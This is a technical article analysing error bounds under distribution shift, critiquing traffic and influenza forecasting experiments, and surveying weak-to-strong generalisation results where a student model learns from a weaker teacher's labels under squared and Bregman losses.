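### A smaller error change with a larger target error

The theorem implies little about accuracy. For example, suppose G_S is +1 or −1 mile per hour with equal probability, and F is independently 30 or 60 with equal probability. The next table gives absolute errors for two possible target labellings.

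| Forecaster | Source error | Target error if G_T = −G_S | Error change | Target error if G_T = 0.8 G_S | Error change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F + G_S | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always 50 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

When the unstable part G_S reverses, F has half the target error of F + G_S. When G_S only weakens to 80% of its former size, the errors of F and F + G_S change by the same amount, but F has four times the target error. The constant forecast is the most robust of the three in the second case, because its error changes least, but it has by far the largest target error in both cases.

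Of the two serious candidates, the one whose error changes strictly less can also have the larger target error. Suppose G_T equals G_S on 90% of inputs and −G_S on the other 10%. F then has an error of 1 in both domains, so its error does not change. The error of F + G_S changes by 0.2, but its target error is 0.2, a fifth of F's.

The tie at 0.8 G_S follows from a general rule for absolute error. If G_T has the same sign as G_S on every input and is never larger in size, the errors of F and F + G_S change by the same amount, so the restricted model is no more robust. Weekend traffic may well resemble this case, with the same commuting routes and weaker peaks. If G_T is a fixed fraction of G_S, the restricted model has the lower target error only when that fraction is below one half.

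### Does the restricted model learn F?

The symmetry assumption supports a separate claim, Lemma 2, that a model in H2 trained on the source labels will learn F. In the proof, the trained model is F plus the correction that best predicts G_S. According to the proof, this correction is the average of G_S under squared error and the median of G_S under absolute error, and both are zero by symmetry.

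The correction can depend on the current speeds nearby, so the best one is the average or median of G_S given those speeds. Under squared error, *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) similarly defines the best predictor on the stable inputs as the average label given those inputs. The lemma therefore needs G_S to be symmetric about zero for each value of the restricted model's inputs. Symmetry over all inputs together would be enough only if the correction had to be a constant.

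Sun and colleagues point out that F and G take their inputs from different sensors, but those inputs can still be correlated. Suppose nearby traffic is slow or fast with equal probability, and earlier traffic at a distant sensor was in the same state 90% of the time. Let G_S be +1 if the distant traffic was slow and −1 if it was fast. Over all inputs, G_S is symmetric about zero, but when the nearby traffic is slow, G_S is +1 with probability 0.9, so its average is 0.8 and its median is 1. A restricted model trained with absolute error will therefore add 1 when the nearby traffic is slow and subtract 1 when it is fast.

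That model has a source error of 0.2. If the unstable part reverses in the target domain, the model's target error is 1.8, compared with 1 for F and 2 for F + G_S. The model has learned most of the unstable part from the nearby speeds, which are correlated with it. Theorem 3 still holds for H2*, but the trained model may not be in H2*.

To support the symmetry assumption, Sun and colleagues subtract their trained model's forecasts from the observed speeds and plot the differences, which look symmetric about zero. This check can't establish the assumption, because training pushes the differences towards an average or median of zero whether the model has learned F alone or F plus a predictable share of G_S. A more informative check would be to fit the restricted model separately to weekday and weekend data and compare the fitted parameters. If the parameters differ clearly, at least one of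 the fitted models has learned something besides F.

### The exact condition for squared error

Squared error violates the triangle inequality, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover it. For this loss, Sun and colleagues also assume that E[G_S G_T] ≤ 0, where E is the average over inputs. In the traffic examples from the follow-up described below, the average could be zero if the training data come from the morning rush hour and the test data from midnight, when demand hardly affects speed. It could be negative if traffic at a sensor two steps away raises speeds in the morning and lowers them in the evening.

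We can find the exact condition by working out both error changes.

- F has a source error of E[G_S²] and a target error of E[G_T²], so its error change is |E[G_T²] − E[G_S²]|.
- F + G_S has a source error of zero and a target error of E[(G_S − G_T)²], so its error change is E[G_S²] + E[G_T²] − 2E[G_S G_T].

The first change is at most the second exactly when

E[G_S G_T] ≤ min( E[G_S²], E[G_T²] ).

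This follows because the sum of two numbers minus their absolute difference is twice the smaller number. Assuming that the average product is zero or negative is therefore sufficient but much stronger than necessary.

If G_S and G_T have the same mean square, the condition always holds, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It can fail only if their mean squares differ and they are strongly correlated. If both have mean zero, the condition is that their correlation is at most the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. For example, the condition fails if G_T = 2G_S with E[G_S²] = 1. The squared error of F then rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3, while that of F + G_S rises from 0 to 1, which reverses the theorem's ranking. Taking the square root of each pooled error makes both changes equal to 1, since the root-mean-square norm satisfies the triangle inequality.

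*On the generalization discrepancy of spatiotemporal dynamics-informed graph convolutional networks*, a July 2024 follow-up by Sun, Chen and colleagues, extends the squared-error result to models that fit imperfectly, provided that ε1 is at least ε2. Imperfect fits matter more under squared error than under a metric loss because they can push the error change above the labelling gap. If a model's mean squared distance from F + G_S is ε, its error change can exceed the gap by as much as 2√(ε × gap). With a gap of 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.4. The same allowance applies to the restricted models, which are near F, and requiring ε1 ≥ ε2 prevents their allowance from being the larger one. Users can't verify this requirement by comparing training losses, because the training labels contain G_S as well as F, so the restricted model's training loss doesn't measure its distance from F.

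### Which model has the lower target error?

Most users care more about this question than about the error change. Under squared error, F has the lower target error when E[G_T²] < E[G_S²] + E[G_T²] − 2E[G_S G_T], which simplifies to

2E[G_S G_T] < E[G_S²].

E[G_T²] cancels from the comparison. The ratio E[G_S G_T] / E[G_S²] is the slope from regressing G_T on G_S without an intercept, which is the multiple of G_S that best predicts G_T. F uses a multiple of 0 and F + G_S uses a multiple of 1, so F has the lower target error when the slope is below one half.

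The conditions for a smaller error change and for a lower target error are different, and every combination of the two can occur. In the next table, E[G_S²] = 1, so F has a source error of 1. F + G_S has a source error of zero, so its target error equals its error change.

| Target labelling | E[G_S G_T] | Target error of F | Error change of F | Target error and error change of F + G_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
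| G_T = −G_S | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| G_T = ±G_S, reversed on 10% of inputs | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| G_T = 0.4 G_S | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| G_T = 2 G_S | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the second and third rows, the model with the smaller error change has the higher target error. That model is F in the second row and the other model in the third. Anyone who ranked the models by error change would choose the wrong one in both rows.

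The choice also depends on the loss. If G_S is ±1 and its sign reverses on a share p of inputs, F has a target error of 1 under both absolute and squared error, while F + G_S has target errors of 2p and 4p respectively. F is therefore better only when p is above one half under absolute error, or above one quarter under squared error.

With a small labelled target sample, the simplest solution is to test both models on it. One can also use the labels to mix the models, by subtracting the restricted model's forecast from the target labels and regressing the result on the difference between the two models' forecasts. The best mixture is F plus the slope times G_S. In the second row of the table, the slope is 0.8 and the mixture has a target error of 0.36, slightly below the 0.4 of F + G_S.

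*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) studies a similar choice between a stable input and an unstable one. The output has two causes, only one of which is observed, and a noisy proxy stands in for the other. The simulations fit one least-squares model to the observed cause alone and another to both the observed cause and the proxy. They use 20 training environments of 100 observations each for every type of shift, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. The model with the observed cause alone does better once the proxy is perturbed heavily enough, and the paper derives an exact condition for when this happens.

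The paper also describes a case where no set of observed inputs keeps a stable relationship with the output, because the average of the unobserved cause shifts. A method that retains only stable relationships then uses no inputs and predicts the overall average. In the simulations, this prediction had a higher error in every environment than the model with the observed cause. Travel demand is an unobserved cause of traffic speed, so the relationship between nearby speeds and the next speed may shift at weekends.

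A third option is to relearn the unstable part in the target domain. The algorithm in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) does this using predictions from the stable inputs in place of target labels. Its guarantees assume a causal structure in which the unstable inputs are effects of the label. Past traffic readings can't be effects of a later speed, so the guarantees don't directly apply to this forecasting problem.

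### When source labels are provably the better choice

The triangle inequality can also show that the full source labels are the safer choice. Suppose a developer can train a model on the source labels f_S or on some other labelling g, perhaps from a different team of annotators or a simplified rule. Assume for now that each model fits its labels exactly. The first model's target error is err(f_S, f_T). The second model's is err(g, f_T), which is at least err(g, f_S) − err(f_S, f_T). The source labels therefore give the lower target error whenever

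err(g, f_S) > 2 err(f_S, f_T),

that is, whenever g is more than twice as far from the source labels as the target labels are.

If g is 0.25 from f_S, and f_T is 0.1 from f_S, the source-trained model has a target error of 0.1, and g has one between 0.15 and 0.35. If g were only 0.15 from f_S, its target error could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, so the distances would not show which model has the lower target error. The factor of 2 can't be reduced in general, because the two models tie if f_T lies exactly halfway between f_S and g, as it can under absolute error.

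Real models don't fit their labels exactly, so if the two training errors are e_S and e_g, the condition becomes err(g, f_S) > 2 err(f_S, f_T) + e_S + e_g. In the example, the conclusion still holds as long as the training errors add up to less than 0.05.

In the traffic problem, F takes the role of g, and the condition under absolute error is that the average of |G_S| is more than twice the average of |G_S − G_T|. It holds for G_T = 0.8 G_S, where the averages are 1 and 0.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the sign of G_S reverses on a share p of inputs, the condition holds only for p below one quarter, but F + G_S wins for p up to one half.

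If the inputs also change, all these distances must be measured on target inputs. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* makes this kind of assumption for several sources, requiring each source's labelling function to be within δ of the target's only on target inputs. A more practical version for two trained models doesn't involve g. If the source-trained model's target error is at most u and the two models disagree by more than 2u on target inputs, the other model's target error is above u. Measuring the disagreement takes only unlabelled target inputs, but the bound u still requires an assumption about the labelling or some target labels.

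With more than two sets of labels, a developer may prefer to combine some of them. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) bound the error from training on every source within a given distance of the target, then choose the distance that minimises the bound. Including a more distant source adds data but also allows labelling that differs more from the target's.

### The traffic experiments

Sun and colleagues tested a restricted model called RDGCN (reaction-diffusion graph convolutional network). It predicts the next speed at a sensor by adding a diffusion term and a reaction term to the current speed. The diffusion term is a weighted sum of the speed differences between the sensor and its neighbours in the direction of the road. The reaction term uses the neighbours in the opposite direction and passes a similar sum through a function that limits its size. In each term, the model learns a weight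 for each link and a constant for each sensor.

The five baselines, STGCN, MTGNN, GTS, STGNCDE and MTGODE, are neural networks that use the last twelve readings. On the Los Angeles data, they have between about 139,000 and 38 million parameters, compared with 872 for RDGCN.

The three data sets record speeds every five minutes:

- Metr-la has 207 sensors in Los Angeles County, from March to June 2012.
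- Pems-bay has 281 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, from January to May 2017. A 2023 workshop paper by Sun, Chen and colleagues, *Reaction-Diffusion Graph Ordinary Differential Equation Networks*, explains that they left out 44 other sensors because the road direction was unclear.
- Seattle-loop is the year of Seattle data mentioned in the first section, from 2015.

Each model was trained on a four-hour window of weekday data and tested on weekend data, hour by hour. In one version, the training data came from 12 consecutive weekdays, chosen at random five times, and a meta-learning method supplied the starting weights. The other version used all the available weekdays. The next table compares the errors of RDGCN and the best baseline in each case, in miles per hour. MAE is the mean absolute error and RMSE is the root-mean-square error. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across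 training windows and test hours.

| Data set | Weekdays used | RDGCN, MAE | Best baseline, MAE | RDGCN, RMSE | Best baseline, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metr-la | 12 | 2.39 ± 0.08 | 2.41 ± 0.22 (MTGNN) | 4.96 ± 0.83 | 5.17 ± 1.16 (MTGNN) |
| Pems-bay | 12 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.06 (STGNCDE) | 1.40 ± 0.05 | 1.41 ± 0.05 (STGCN) |
| Seattle-loop | 12 | 2.16 ± 0.05 | 2.20 ± 0.08 (STGCN) | 3.44 ± 0.18 | 3.92 ± 0.37 (MTGNN) |
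| Metr-la | All | 2.38 ± 0.13 | 2.31 ± 0.43 (MTGODE) | 3.90 ± 0.10 | 4.02 ± 0.31 (MTGNN) |
| Pems-bay | All | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.02 (MTGODE) | 1.38 ± 0.04 | 1.36 ± 0.04 (MTGODE) |
| Seattle-loop | All | 2.18 ± 0.06 | 2.81 ± 0.65 (MTGNN) | 3.58 ± 0.05 | 3.81 ± 0.65 (MTGNN) |

RDGCN has the lowest error in nine of the twelve comparisons, which is a good result for a model with so few parameters. Most of its margins over the best baseline are small, but no single baseline is close to it in every comparison. MTGODE, for example, has the lowest error in two comparisons with all the weekdays, but its MAE on the Seattle data is 3.21.

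Baselines also did better in some time windows, such as MTGNN on the Seattle data when trained on weekday mornings from 8:00 to 12:00. Sun and colleagues suggest that weekdays and weekends sometimes differ little, as when a training weekday is a holiday. They also suspect that MTGNN and MTGODE can give more weight to short-term patterns, which would make them more like the restricted model.

Some of the baseline figures are questionable. The largest margin in MAE is on the Seattle data with all weekdays, where MTGNN has 2.81 ± 0.65. The workshop paper gives 2.18 ± 0.06 for the same entry, which would turn the margin into a tie, and neither paper explains the difference. On Pems-bay with all weekdays, MTGNN has 1.85 ± 0.38 for both MAE and RMSE, and STGCN's RMSE is slightly below its MAE. For a single set of forecasts, the RMSE can't be lower than the MAE, and the two are equal only if every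 sensor has the same absolute error. Unless the two columns come from separately trained models, some of these entries are probably wrong.

### What the traffic results say about the theorem

The theorem is about how much a model's error changes between weekdays and weekends, but the tables report only weekend errors. Without errors on held-out weekdays, they don't show which model's error changed less. RDGCN's errors vary little across training windows, which is a useful kind of stability but doesn't measure the change from weekdays to weekends. The theorem also doesn't predict that the restricted model will have the lower weekend error, since that depends on how G_S and G_T are related.

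The inputs probably changed as well. A model trained on weekdays from 8:00 to 12:00 might face a test at 13:00 on a Saturday, so the assumption that S = T is doubtful. Sun and colleagues' motivating example also suggests that the inputs changed. They used an explanation tool to find the three sensors that most influenced one STGCN forecast. On weekday test data these were near the target sensor, and on weekend data they were too far away for a car to reach the target within five minutes. The trained network was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the inputs or from noise in the tool.

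A shortage of training data explains part of the restricted model's advantage. In the workshop paper, with 12 weekdays of Metr-la data and no meta-learning, the best baseline had an MAE of 2.94, against 2.36 for the restricted model. With meta-learning, the figures were 2.41 and 2.38. Meta-learning removed almost all of the gap even though it used only weekday data, which gave the baselines no information about weekends.

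In the workshop results, more weekday data did not consistently make the baselines' weekend forecasts worse, as it should have if their main problem were learning weekday patterns too well. Leaving out the doubtful Pems-bay entries, the results include six combinations of baseline and data set without meta-learning. Using all the weekdays instead of 12 raised the weekend MAE in three of them and lowered it in the other three.

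A more direct test would be to train the same architecture with and without the history and the distant sensors, on the same hours of the day, and report both weekday and weekend errors. The follow-up by Sun and colleagues repeats the original comparison without this test. In its ablation of the equation, models with only the reaction term or only the diffusion term did worse in at least one time period. That supports the choice of equation, but all the models in the ablation leave out G.

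### The influenza experiments

Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison on weekly cases of influenza-like illness. One data set covers 47 Japanese prefectures over 347 weeks, and the other 49 US states over 834 weeks. They trained on winter and summer and tested on spring and autumn. Their model, SIRGCN, includes a standard equation for epidemics, in which people go from susceptible to infectious to recovered, and travel between regions spreads the infection. The baselines were two neural networks, ColaGNN and EpiGNN. Errors are in numbers of cases.

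| Data set | Error | SIRGCN | ColaGNN | EpiGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | MAE | 342 ± 22 | 356 ± 21 | 466 ± 24 |
| Japan | RMSE | 863 ± 44 | 901 ± 53 | 922 ± 69 |
| United States | MAE | 41 ± 4 | 46 ± 3 | 66 ± 6 |
| United States | RMSE | 121 ± 10 | 130 ± 12 | 178 ± 16 |

SIRGCN has the lowest average error in every row, but its lead over ColaGNN is at most about one standard deviation, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the lead isn't significant. On the Japanese data, SIRGCN has 181 parameters, compared with 4,272 for ColaGNN and 16,875 for EpiGNN.

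As with traffic, the results do not include errors for the training seasons. SIRGCN also fits the theorem less well than RDGCN does, because it uses both history and distant locations, which the theorem's restricted class excludes. It estimates how many people have recovered by adding up the cases since the start of the epidemic, and it uses flight data to link regions that may be far apart.

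## Train on another model's labels under squared error

Sometimes the source labels are the predictions of another, less accurate model. The triangle inequality allows the new model's errors to add to the errors in its labels. Under squared error, a different argument can rule this out and guarantee that the new model is more accurate than its labels.

In this section, a student model h trains on labels from a teacher model f_S, and f_T is the truth. Both domains have the same inputs, and err(h, g) is the mean squared difference between h and g. The teacher's error, err(f_S, f_T), is the labelling gap. The student's source error, err(h, f_S), measures how far the student departs from the teacher's labels and is called the misfit in this literature.

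Interest in this problem grew after 2023, when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 and found that it outperformed GPT-2 on the true labels. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation, and used the weak model to stand in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### The projection inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

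err(h, f_T) ≤ err(f_S, f_T) − err(h, f_S)

if H is convex, H contains f_T, and h has the smallest misfit of any member of H. (A class is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member.) The usual bound adds the source error to the labelling gap, whereas this one subtracts it.

The proof compares h with functions slightly closer to the truth.

1. For any t between 0 and 1, the function h + t(f_T − h) is a weighted average of h and f_T, so it belongs to H. Its misfit is therefore at least that of h.
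2. Its misfit expands to err(h, f_S) + 2tC + t²·err(h, f_T), where C is the average of (f_T − h)(h − f_S). Hence 2C + t·err(h, f_T) ≥ 0 for every positive t, and letting t shrink to zero gives C ≥ 0.
3. Writing f_T − f_S as (f_T − h) + (h − f_S) and squaring gives err(f_S, f_T) = err(h, f_T) + err(h, f_S) + 2C. Dropping 2C and rearranging gives the result.

h is the projection of the teacher onto H, and the triangle formed by the teacher, the student and the truth has an angle of at least 90° at the student. If H is a linear class, such as all weighted sums of some fixed features, t can also be negative, so C is zero and the student's gain over the teacher exactly equals the misfit.

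Suppose the teacher's error is 0.09 and the misfit is 0.05. The projection inequality limits the student's error to at most 0.04. The triangle inequality for root-mean-square error gives a weaker upper bound of (0.3 + 0.224)², or about 0.27, which is three times the teacher's error. The reverse triangle inequality gives a lower bound of (0.3 − 0.224)², or about 0.006.

Measuring the misfit takes only unlabelled inputs, but the limit of 0.04 also depends on the teacher's error, and measuring that requires some true labels. Without those labels, the theorem still guarantees that the student improves on the teacher by at least the misfit.

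The student corrects only those of the teacher's errors that H cannot reproduce. If the teacher belongs to H, the student copies it, and both the misfit and the gain are zero. For example, suppose the truth is the sum of two independent features and the teacher uses only one. A linear student with access to both will still learn to use only that one. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) likewise concludes that no amount of imitation recovers a factor missing from the teacher.

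### Experiments with squared error

Charikar and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only a final linear layer on the teacher's labels, which makes H a linear class. In their synthetic tests, a two-layer teacher labelled data for an eight-layer student on 100 tasks, and the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. For a linear class, this equality follows algebraically if H contains the true function and the sample is large, so the result mainly confirms that those conditions nearly held.

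They also predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the teachers were eight much smaller networks of different widths. The next table gives results for two of the eight teachers on each data set, averaged over three splits.

| Data set | Teacher's width | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
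| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Lipop | 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 |
| ESOL | 24 | 0.49 | 1.63 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| FreeSolv | 64 | 2.91 | 3.84 |

The last column exceeds the one before it in all 24 combinations of teacher and data set, which could not happen if the theorem's conditions held. The negative limits also cannot be valid, because a squared error is never negative. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms they leave out are not negligible.

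The difference was more useful for choosing among students. The student with the smallest difference had the lowest error on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, the student with the smallest difference had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student.

### Which other losses the result covers

A loss can satisfy the triangle inequality and still violate the projection inequality. Suppose the truth is 0 everywhere, H contains all constants, and the teacher predicts 1 on 60% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Under squared error, the student learns the mean, 0.6. Its error is 0.36, which is the teacher's error of 0.6 minus the misfit of 0.24. Under absolute error, the student learns the median, 1. Its error is 1, which is the teacher's error of 0.6 plus the misfit of 0.4, the largest error the triangle inequality allows.

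Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to Bregman divergences. To build one, take a strictly convex function ψ and measure how far ψ(a) lies above the tangent to ψ at b:

D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)(a − b).

Choosing ψ(a) = a² gives squared error. Other choices give the KL divergence, the logistic loss and the Itakura–Saito divergence, which depends only on the ratio of a to b. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on the true labels, so the result also covers gains in cross-entropy. It doesn't cover absolute error or the 0-1 loss, which are not Bregman divergences, so a guaranteed fall in cross-entropy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

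Most Bregman divergences are not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. The student must minimise the average of D(h, f_S), and the conclusion is that

D(f_T, h) ≤ D(f_T, f_S) − D(h, f_S), on average over inputs.

For classification, this means minimising the reverse KL divergence, which takes the student's probabilities as its first argument. The theorem does not cover standard cross-entropy training, which puts the teacher's first. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proved the same result for reverse KL. It also showed that, with either order, the student's error is below the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the divergence between them. A student that fits its teacher very closely therefore can't improve on it much.

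Evidence that reversing the loss helps in practice is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that it improved language models in most settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders for six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models on two data sets for judging chatbot replies. Reversed cross-entropy gave higher accuracy for all six pairs on HH-RLHF but for only one of six on CAI-Harmless. Using the reversed loss only where the teacher was unsure beat standard cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.03 to 3.2 percentage points.

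### If the class is not convex

If H is not convex, the student can be much worse than the teacher even when H contains the truth. Suppose the truth is 0 everywhere, the teacher always predicts 0.3, and H contains only the constants 0 and 0.524. The squared distance from the teacher is 0.09 for 0 and 0.05 for 0.524, so the student picks 0.524. Its error is 0.27, compared with the teacher's 0.09, and is the largest possible under the triangle inequality.

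Neural networks with all layers trainable do not form a convex class. Neither do ordinary classifiers with a single trainable layer, because the average of two softmax outputs is usually not the softmax output of another linear layer. To address this, Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k such layers, called heads. For c classes, this adds an error term of order √(c/k), provided that H contains the truth and the predicted probabilities stay away from zero.

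They tested this with k = 100 on four text data sets, with GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions of it as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, so the inequality did not hold.

The relation between gain and misfit may still hold in some cases where convexity fails. Charikar and colleagues repeated a synthetic test with a non-linear function after the final layer, and the gain still tracked the misfit for all three functions they tried.

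Xu and colleagues avoid assuming either convexity or a truth inside H. Their version for squared error, averaged over random training runs, is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2R·√(student's error).

R is the root-mean-square distance between the student's predictions and the average predictions of all the teachers that could have led to that student. If R is zero, the student improves on the teacher by at least the misfit. R is hard to measure because one usually has a single teacher. The last term also contains the student's error, which is unknown.

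In a ridge-regression example, R provably goes to zero as the student grows, while the misfit stays positive. The example is less encouraging than it sounds, because what the teachers have in common becomes negligible next to their random differences, so a student that always predicted zero would do even better.

The experiments with fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models are closer to practice. Students trained on the combined predictions of several teachers had a lower test loss than students with one teacher, as expected from the formula.

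### If the truth lies outside the class

Let ε be the lowest target error in H, reached by k_T. The proof then needs one more step, because moving from h towards f_T leaves the class. Split C into the average of (k_T − h)(h − f_S), which is still non-negative, and the average of (f_T − k_T)(h − f_S). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second part is at least −√(ε × misfit). Hence

err(h, f_T) ≤ err(f_S, f_T) − misfit + 2√(ε × misfit).

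In the numerical example, ε = 0.0025 raises the limit from 0.04 to 0.062. The student is guaranteed to have a lower error than the teacher if ε is below 0.0125, a quarter of the misfit. Charikar and colleagues state a similar result with a correction of order √ε.

This probably explains much of the shortfall in the GPT-2 experiments. Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that their students had substantial test loss even when trained on true labels. When they measured errors against the best such student's predictions instead of the true labels, the gain matched the misfit more closely. That supports their explanation, but a user who cares about error against the true labels still has to allow for ε.

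A larger network does not always have a smaller ε. When Charikar and colleagues cut pretraining from ten tasks of 2,000 examples each to five tasks of 250, the eight-layer student learned worse features than its two-layer teacher. Training on the teacher's labels then reduced accuracy by about the size of the misfit.

### If the student fits the teacher too loosely or too closely

With a finite sample, the student only approximately minimises the misfit. If its misfit is δ above the minimum, the projection inequality, applied to the student in place of f_T, bounds its squared distance from the exact minimiser by δ. If the exact minimiser has an error of at most 0.04 and δ is 0.0025, the student's error is at most (0.2 + 0.05)² = 0.0625. Since δ shrinks roughly like 1/√n for n examples, the added term √δ shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data.

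A very flexible student has the opposite problem, because H then contains the teacher and an exact fit reproduces the teacher's errors. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that stopping training early can prevent this. Their teacher and student are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, and the student is much wider. The student learns the broad patterns in the labels first, and most of the teacher's errors are in finer patterns that it learns later.

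There is a limit to how much this can reduce the error. If the truth is scaled to have a mean square of 1, and the teacher is the best fit its features allow, with an error of 0.09, then the teacher's output equals 0.91 times the truth plus an uncorrelated remainder with a mean square of 0.082. A student that removed the whole remainder would still predict 0.91 times the truth, with an error of 0.09² = 0.0081.

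Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found stopping times at which the student's error is of this squared order. Their result relies on a Gaussian approximation and a truth with a single level of complexity. If the truth mixes several levels, those levels may need different stopping times, and the gain can be smaller.

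Medvedev and colleagues conclude that the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a ridge-regression model, the student can learn at the best possible rate even if the teacher's error never falls with more data. The two results probably differ because the teachers err for different reasons. Random noise in a teacher's predictions can average out over many examples, but if a teacher's predictions shrink the true values everywhere, the student's training labels contain no evidence of the shrinkage.

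More teacher labels can also make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the gain is largest at an intermediate number of labels, even when the student has more features than its teacher. It cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding labels eventually removed the gain in language models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which includes language-model experiments, warns against training too long on weak labels.

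### If the inputs change

The projection inequality compares the student's and teacher's errors on the inputs used for training. Suppose the true label is always 0, the teacher always predicts 0.3, and H contains the functions wx. If x is 1 on every source input, the student learns w = 0.3 and matches the teacher. If x is 3 on every target input, the student predicts 0.9 there, so its squared error is 0.81, while the teacher's is 0.09.

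The discrepancy repairs the guarantee. Since h and f_T both belong to H, the student's error can rise by at most the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy between source and target, so

err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(f_S, f_T) − err_S(h, f_S) + disc_h(S, T).

No joint error appears, because the theorem already assumes that H contains the truth.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies a different shift, between the teacher's training data and the student's. The teacher learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled corrupted ones for the student. On 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than the teacher. The shift can't fully explain this result, because the theorem allows any teacher and the student was trained and tested on the same kind of image. But the theorem doesn't cover accuracy or standard cross-entropy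 training. Jeon and colleagues had more success using several teachers and having the student learn how much weight to give each one during training. On text classification with Llama and Qwen models, they report a 57% improvement over the best alternative.

Another approach is to discard doubtful labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a language model's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. The teacher's error is lower on the inputs that remain, but they are probably easier than those the student will meet in use, so a guarantee would again need a discrepancy term.

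Whether a weak teacher helps can depend on the test inputs. In the pretraining experiments of *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, but weaker teachers generally helped on other kinds of text.
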